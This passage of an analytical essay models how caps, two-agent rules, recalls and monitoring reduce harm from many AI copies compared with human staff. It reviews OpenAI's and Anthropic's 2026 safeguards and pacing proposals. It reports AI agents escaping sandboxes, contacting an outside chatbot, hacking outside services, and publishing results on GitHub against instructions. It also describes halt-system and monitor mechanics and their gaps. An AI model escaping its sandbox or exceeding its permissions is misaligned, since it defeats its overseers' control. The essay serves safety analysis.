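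A cap on what each agent can lose works equally well for people and copies because it doesn't depend on agents differing from one another. A cap of £10,000 cuts the expected harm by 99 percent in each organisation. A thousand defective copies could still lose £10 million, so the organisation using copies also needs a cap on the whole group. A group cap of £100,000 would make almost no difference to the people, since more than ten of them would have to be unreliable to exceed it.

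| Safeguards added to screening | Expected harm, 1,000 people | Expected harm, 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | £1 million | £1 million |
| Two-agent rule | £1,000 | £1 million |
| Cap of £10,000 per agent | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Two-agent rule and cap per agent | £10 | £10,000 |
| Both, and a cap of £100,000 on the group | £10 | £100 |

These figures leave out the cost of the safeguards and assume the caps hold. If the agents can rewrite the software that enforces a cap, a defect they share may also disable the cap.

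### Situational failures and a different checker

Real copies can also fail because of their situation, for instance when one reads a planted message. Real people are not fully independent, since a pay cut can affect all of them at once. The joint-failure formula covers these cases by varying the error correlation within a pair.

| Pair | Assumed error correlation | Chance that both are unreliable |
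|---|---|---|
| Two unconnected people | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two people under a slight shared pressure | 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Two copies, with 1 percent of their risk shared | 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| A copy and a model from another family | 0.40 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Two copies, with half of their risk shared | 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Two copies, with all of their risk shared | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even a small shared risk accounts for most of the chance that a pair of copies fails. If only 1 percent of a copy's risk comes from a shared defect, a pair of copies is 11 times as likely to fail as a pair of unconnected people. An organisation would probably struggle to show that the shared part was smaller than that.

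The 0.40 figure for a different model family is the correlation Begin and colleagues measured on quiz questions. Hidden defects may be more closely correlated than quiz mistakes, or much less. If the two families' defects were unrelated, the chance that both families were defective would be one in a million, the same as for two people. If both were defective, all 500 pairs would be bad at once. The average number of bad pairs would therefore be the same as for people, but it would come from one very unlikely disaster.

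### How harm grows with the number of unreliable agents

So far, we have assumed that ten unreliable agents do ten times as much damage as one. That may be true of petty theft, but it isn't true of a database that one agent can destroy, because the other nine have nothing left to delete. It also isn't true where agents can help each other, for example if one disables an alarm while another copies the files. The next table leaves out the two-agent rule and the caps.

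| How harm grows | Expected harm, 1,000 people | Expected harm, 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| One unreliable agent does all the damage, £1 million in total | £632,000 | £1,000 |
| In proportion to their number | £1 million | £1 million |
| With the square of their number, so two do four times as much as one | £2 million | £1 billion |

The last figure is only an illustration, because an organisation would lose everything long before 1,000 copies had done a million times as much damage as one. But the table shows that neither workforce is safer in general. Copies are much safer where a single saboteur could ruin the organisation, and much more dangerous where harm requires many participants. Would-be human conspirators have to find and trust each other first, and most never try, whereas copies with the same defect might act together without communicating.

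### Recalling every copy

Misconduct by one copy is evidence about all the others, whereas an employer who catches one thief learns little about the other 999 employees if people fail independently. To see how strong this evidence is, suppose each copy has a 0.001 chance of a situational failure, in addition to the 0.001 chance of a defect that affects them all.

If an auditor picks one copy at random and finds that it has misbehaved, there is about a 50 percent chance that the other 999 are defective too. Leaving them running would cost about £500 million on average.

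A report that at least one of the thousand copies has misbehaved is much weaker evidence of a shared defect, because situational failures alone would produce such a report 63 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a shared defect is then only about one in 630. But the expected loss from leaving the other copies running is still about £1.6 million, so a recall is worthwhile if it costs less than that. If a £10,000 cap on each copy works, the expected loss falls to about £16,000, and the organisation can reasonably investigate before deciding on a recall.

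Engineers can also run a test that no personnel officer can run on a person. They can give fresh copies the same records and instructions that the misbehaving copy had, with any suspicious message removed. If the fresh copies misbehave as well, the fault is probably in the weights. If they misbehave only when the message is present, the weights may still make every copy vulnerable to it.

*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes how an agent in training found a gap in the network filter of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. In September 2026, OpenAI permanently ended that model's training and paused work on its most capable models. An employer who caught one engineer doing the same thing as the agent would hardly dismiss the rest of the department, but the decision makes sense for a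 model because any later copy would have come from the same training.

A company can recall only the copies it controls. Stan also reports that experts have doubts about legally required "kill switches", because large models run in data centres around the world, some of which the developer may not control. If a developer has published the weights, it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. A company with no substitute model will also be tempted to blame the first failure on the situation.

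### Where the next pound does most good

The cost of screening people rises with their number, but a developer tests a model once, however many copies it runs. Suppose that £1 million of extra testing would cut the chance of a defect by a tenth, from 0.001 to 0.0009. If each unreliable agent does £1 million of damage, the testing saves an average of £100 per copy. It loses money with 1,000 copies and breaks even with 10,000. With 100,000 copies, it prevents £10 million of damage on average, ten times its cost. If an extra check on each employee had the same effect but cost £1,000 per person, it would lose money at any number of employees.

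Once people have passed reasonable screening, the next pound should therefore usually be spent on constraint. In the example, the two-person rule saves £999 per employee. If a second person costs £40,000 a year and sensitive acts take up 1 percent of working time, the rule costs £400 per employee. It would cost more than it saves if those acts took up more than about 2.5 percent of the time, which is one reason to keep the number of sensitive acts small.

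For copies, developers should first fund limits that don't rely on agents failing independently, such as narrow permissions and a cap on the group's total losses. Once engineers have written these limits, applying them to a thousand copies costs little. The next priority depends on scale. A developer whose model will run as millions of copies can justify very expensive testing, at least until more trials would only repeat situations already tested. The money is then better spent on untested situations or on a checker that fails for different reasons. Adding more copies of the same model as checkers should come last, unless most of the risk is situational.

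Good constraints also reduce the value of further testing. With a cap of £10,000 per copy, the same £1 million of tests saves only £1 per copy, so it takes a million copies to break even. Selection matters more for harms that nobody knows how to cap, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

Continuous monitoring does take more computing as the number of copies grows. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the model activity it covers, though the figure varies a good deal between tasks. At that rate, monitoring 1,000 copies takes about as much computing as running 200 more.

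### What OpenAI does

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI then tightened its procedures, and in August it named three safeguards, which fit the two strategies well. Alignment makes harmful acts less likely, so it lowers p. Security limits what a model can reach, so it lowers q and L. Monitoring catches harmful acts in progress and provides evidence about the model.

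In November the company published a fuller account, *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now moves from research to use by employees, and then to public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules for the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The table sorts the main parts of both documents.

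| Measure | Strategy | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests before employees use a model | Selection | They check whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe acts |
| OpenAI's training without live internet access | Constraint | It applies to every model, whatever the tests found |
| OpenAI's halt system | Constraint | It stops a job without anyone having to judge the whole model |
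| OpenAI's safety cases | Both | They support a decision to continue training, partly with evidence about constraints |
| Amodei's mandatory testing, with government power to block a model | Selection | It keeps an unacceptable model out of use |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Constraint on the company | Outsiders watch how it manages risk |
| Amodei's waiting period | Mainly constraint | It bars a new model from some work for a time, even if the model has passed its tests |

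OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This is at least evidence that the company's review can block a release that would bring in money. But OpenAI judges its own models. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Outside parties also test the most capable models, though OpenAI decides what to do with the results.

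The halt system, *Control Room*, tracks every job in OpenAI's research systems that runs a model. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitor sends Control Room the number of a suspicious job. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if not. Stopping a job this way can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions for a short time before checking them again. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses all the requests the system covers, so a fault stops work instead of removing the safeguard. Control Room doesn't cover OpenAI's public services, which have their own shutdown arrangements.

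The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor orders a stop. In the September incident, an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful message, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Under the company's August rules, staff already had to pause an activity after the most serious kind of alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was false. The rule is sensible because a short pause does little harm if the alarm is mistaken, but in September either the rule did not apply or nobody followed it in time.

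OpenAI's monitoring begins with detectors that read a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Such a detector may be a more independent check than a second copy of the model, because it doesn't rely on a model's judgment. The company also has teams of its models try to break out of its sandboxes, and it expects models to do most of its security work soon. Models can test the sandboxes constantly, but if they share a defect, they could leave the same gap untested every time.

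Another case shows why the review can't rely on tests alone. OpenAI told a model that could work for long periods to post some results only to an internal chat service. The model instead followed a benchmark's instructions to publish them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so. OpenAI paused employees' access to the model, added a monitor that checks whole sessions instead of single actions, and then replayed a small set of earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Because engineers had designed the monitor with such failures in mind, the replay is much better evidence about those cases than about new ones.

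Since September OpenAI has also wanted a written *safety case* before it continues any major run of *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that agents escaped from test environments in at least 80 incidents, and asked a court to order safeguards.

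### Amodei's proposals and the objections

Amodei's plan would require companies to assess risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release. Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build later ones. The law would also limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

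The waiting period addresses a harm that the thousand-copy example leaves out. A defective model that helps build its successor might pass on its defect, and recalling the current copies would not undo that. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days. The company has also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

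Amodei suggests that the industry wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests this in a mathematical model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delays *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any person, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

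His November plan partly addresses this, since the wait is only one of its five parts and another would limit the industry's overall pace. The wait can also be useful even if it barely delays superintelligence, because it gives testers time to find a defect before the model starts work on its successor. Its value depends on how testers use the time, and sixty days of familiar tests would add little.

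Limiting the overall pace requires measuring it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Companies would cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The limits would constrain everyone, since loss measures a model's ability rather than its reliability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a company could make a model much better at writing code without changing its loss.

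Other critics think the plan is far too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. Amodei had rejected a pause in the essay as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development, but as slowly as possible without falling behind. They disagree mostly about how quickly p can fall. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", while Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence.

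Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it, which seems fair, at least about the essay's opening. "Very small" also needs a number before anyone can act on it. In the thousand-copy example, the chance of a shared defect was only 0.1 percent, but the expected loss was still £1 million and the possible loss was £1 billion.

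Responding to Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that AI companies should not police themselves, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. By November Amodei was calling for binding law. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company that does not cooperate can put everybody at risk. That answers much of Karpf's objection, although Anthropic still has an interest in what the law requires.

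Outside evaluators, like the second person in a nuclear store, also need enough independence to raise the alarm. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was unusually well informed, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster, a reasonable concern for a company that wants to slow the race. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the removals, but readers can't check its reasoning. Amodei's proposal that companies share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators would help only if those who see the details can also block a model.
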